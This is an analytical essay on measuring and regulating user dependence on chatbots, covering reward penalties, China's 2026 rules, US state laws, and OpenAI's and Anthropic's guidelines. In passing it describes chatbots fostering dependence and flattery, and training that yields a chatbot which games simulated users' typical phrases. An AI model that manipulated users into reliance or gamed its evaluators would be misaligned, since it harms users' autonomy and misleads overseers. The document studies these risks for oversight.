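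Planned breaks show what people do without the chatbot. The evidence so far comes from product updates that upset users and from experiments in which people stayed off social media. A company could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to go without the chatbot for a week, then compare how the two halves cope. This would give an answer quickly, but it could distress the most dependent people, and excluding them for their safety would make dependence look rarer than it is. Volunteers might also switch to a rival's chatbot and appear to cope well. If the man who asks about trains knew when the break was coming, he could have the chatbot make a week of decisions for him in advance.

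Experiments with simulated users take hours instead of months and put nobody at risk. OpenAI's launch tests for emotional reliance and *CoMPASS* both use simulated users, but neither can show whether real people become dependent. Training on simulated users can also produce a chatbot that responds well to their typical phrases. For example, it might recommend seeing friends whenever someone says they are lonely, but still encourage dependence in people who never use those words.

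Because these methods work at different speeds, a company could combine them. During training, a judge model would score simulated conversations for how much they encourage dependence, and the reward would fall by λ times that score. Every few months, the company would survey real users to check whether dependence was above the limit, and update λ accordingly. Unlike Baldo and colleagues' method, which revises the list of penalised habits, this one adjusts the size of the penalty. If λ kept rising and the survey results didn't improve, the judge would probably be missing the habit responsible, and raising λ further would mostly make the system worse in other ways.

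Tests that users take without the chatbot and planned breaks from it are better kept out of training. If the reward doesn't depend on their results, training has no tendency to distort them, and they can be used to check the other measures. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a chatbot under a limit on real users' dependence, so it is unclear how well such a limit would work.

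### China's rules on emotional dependence

Regulators can also prohibit a purpose or an outcome and let the company decide how to comply. In April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for chatbots that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational services that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they might not protect someone who depends on an ordinary assistant for small decisions.

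City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, includes two provisions that directly address dependence. Under Article 8, providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Under Article 10, they may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

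Translations of Article 8 differ on whether a violation requires all the elements or only one. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's English summary, also joins the elements with "and". But Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an article on a Chinese government website, uses "or". If all the elements are required, a chatbot could make someone with a happy marriage highly dependent without breaking the rule. If one is enough, a provider could break it just by flattering people too much.

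Article 10 is closer to the company goals that Cunningham and colleagues describe than to the weights in an objective. An auditor would have to look for evidence of intent in plans, launch decisions and internal messages. A company is unlikely to write down that it wants dependent users and much more likely to set a target for daily users, which Article 10 doesn't mention.

Some of the other duties are far easier to check. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full translation this duty covers all users, although Latham & Watkins present it as a duty towards those who show signs of dependence. If the provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also display a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI. When users ask to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. An inspector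 could test the two-hour reminder and the exit rule in an afternoon.

The two-hour reminder would rarely affect the people in the MIT and OpenAI trial, whose heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Someone who sends ten short messages a day would never trigger it. The rule about leaving is better targeted because it prohibits a particular way of keeping people from leaving, however long they have been talking.

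Providers must assess the safety of their service before launching it, after major technical changes, and once they have a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial authorities review the reports each year and can inspect a provider that hasn't done the required assessment. In City-Yuwa's translation, the list of topics to assess includes the number of users and how long they use the service, but doesn't mention dependence. Unless regulators ask for more, they will receive an engagement measure and have to infer dependence from it.

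Article 16 also makes it harder for a provider to measure dependence better. It generally requires separate consent before a company trains a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. Conversations that reveal someone's state of mind may well count as sensitive, and the people who consent could differ from those who don't.

Where no other law sets a penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These sums are trivial for a large company, so the power to suspend new registrations or shut down the service is a much stronger deterrent.

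Chinese experts have also called for more precise rules. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules need better definitions and use too narrow a criterion to identify vulnerable people. They would consider a person's mental state and add a risk assessment in advance. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Economic Information Daily that the rules still need supporting technical standards. Such a standard could specify a questionnaire and a maximum score, which would turn Article 8 into something like the limit D ≤ c.

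### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly taken a different approach to companion chatbots. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the draft of China's rules with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the American approach lets users decide the form and extent of an artificial relationship, and the law intervenes only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm. China, in contrast, treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design. By this description, a New Yorker could become very dependent on a chatbot without the company violating the state's earlier law.

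New York's law of October 2026 goes further, but only for children. AlgeriaTech reports that it bans engagement features that override safety guardrails. To check compliance, an auditor could collect conversations in which the safe reply and the engaging reply differ, such as a child saying goodnight at two in the morning, and see which one the chatbot gives. But this would only test guardrails that exist. If a company has no guardrail against dependence, encouraging dependence would not in itself violate the ban.

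### What developers have promised

Developers' own guidelines describe how a chatbot should behave in more detail than these laws do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbids any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The rule is at the "root" level, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. Under the same section, the chatbot should also help people build tools for finding their own way and avoid making decisions for them. In one example, a user asks whether to leave a partner. A good reply helps the user think about what has changed, while simply answering yes violates the rule.

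This is the closest any of these texts comes to the case of the man who can't choose a train. But the example concerns a major decision, and most people would find a chatbot that refused to recommend a train tiresome. To apply the rule sensibly, the chatbot would need information about how often the man asks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation and has to rely on what the current interaction shows.

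A section of the same document prohibits the model from pursuing goals of its own. In the October 2025 version, its examples of such goals include revenue for OpenAI but not time spent in the product. By March 2026, OpenAI described the section as also covering "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI says that such commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour and concern the intent behind training. An outsider who reads conversations can't verify that intent, though someone with access to the reward signals and launch records could check part of it.

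OpenAI also publishes a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the document as possible with a small number of examples, so outsiders can check specific replies. The company acknowledges a gap between the document and its products, and usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of its models' behavior. An auditor who found a violation would therefore have to ask whether OpenAI had broken a promise or had not yet reached a goal.

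OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that a company can correct a visible habit quickly. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the endings that users had complained about. Users can notice and report a teaser after a single reply, but they are less likely to notice that they are gradually losing confidence in their own judgement.

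Someone also has to decide which kinds of attachment are harmful. OpenAI had clinicians help define "unhealthy attachment", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. Auditors would need that definition and enough examples to judge the same case the same way.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement. The chatbot may support someone emotionally while showing that it wants them to have other support too, and it should treat reliance differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. Askell and Carlsmith worry that rigid rules can backfire. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself before helping them.

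That is a good reason to avoid a crude rule about dependence, such as ending every emotional conversation after ten minutes. But it makes compliance harder to verify, because a transcript usually doesn't show whether the person would endorse their reliance on reflection. An auditor would have to interview users, perhaps after a break from the chatbot, since people may judge their reliance differently after trying to manage without it.

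| Rule | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Zero or negative weight on engagement | The training objective |
| Reminder after every two hours (China) | The product and a clock |
| No obstruction when a user wants to leave (China) | Test conversations |
| Dependence must not be a goal of the service (China) | Internal plans, messages and launch records |
| Help users decide without deciding for them (OpenAI) | Many conversations, with each user's history |
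| No induced dependence that damages relationships (China) | Months of data on users and a comparison group |
| Only reliance that people would endorse on reflection (Anthropic) | Interviews with users |

### The case for keeping the sign constraint

The rules that target the harm most directly are mostly the hardest to check, which is one reason to keep the sign constraint as well. It takes little effort to apply and is easy to inspect wherever the objective is a written formula. It also removes one direct incentive that a company might otherwise strengthen a little with every update.

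Askell and Carlsmith make an argument that supports such a rule, although theirs is about how to guide Claude, not companies. They say that clear rules "make violations easier to identify" and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. They think rules make most sense where errors have severe consequences, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more is poorly placed to judge how much use is good for them. So it seems reasonable to give the company no discretion over the sign of the weight, while leaving the chatbot some discretion in individual conversations.

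The sign constraint still adds protection when a company also limits dependence, because the measure of dependence will miss things. Suppose that users value help, flattery and hand-holding equally, that a survey detects only flattery, and that the company limits flattery to 0.3. Unlike before, hand-holding also takes up time. With zero weight on minutes, help and hand-holding are both 0.67. With a weight of +0.5, hand-holding rises to 0.79 and help falls to 0.53, while flattery stays at 0.3. The survey doesn't detect this change, so only the sign constraint protects users from the extra hand-holding.

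Measuring dependence also weakens the best objection to the sign constraint. In the earlier example where ratings were h + 2d and engagement was h + d, the correct weight on engagement was +3, because engagement was the only way to separate help from the dependence-forming behaviour d. If the company can measure d directly, it can use

ratings − 3d = h − d

and doesn't need engagement at all. A company that argues for a positive weight because use is a sign of help should therefore have to explain why it can't measure dependence instead.

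The rule would protect people better if it also covered the choice of which model to release. A company could promise never to count a higher return rate in a candidate model's favour, and let an inspector read the records of each launch decision. This would be harder to enforce than a rule about a formula, because executives could choose the model with the most return visits and record a different reason, such as its tone.
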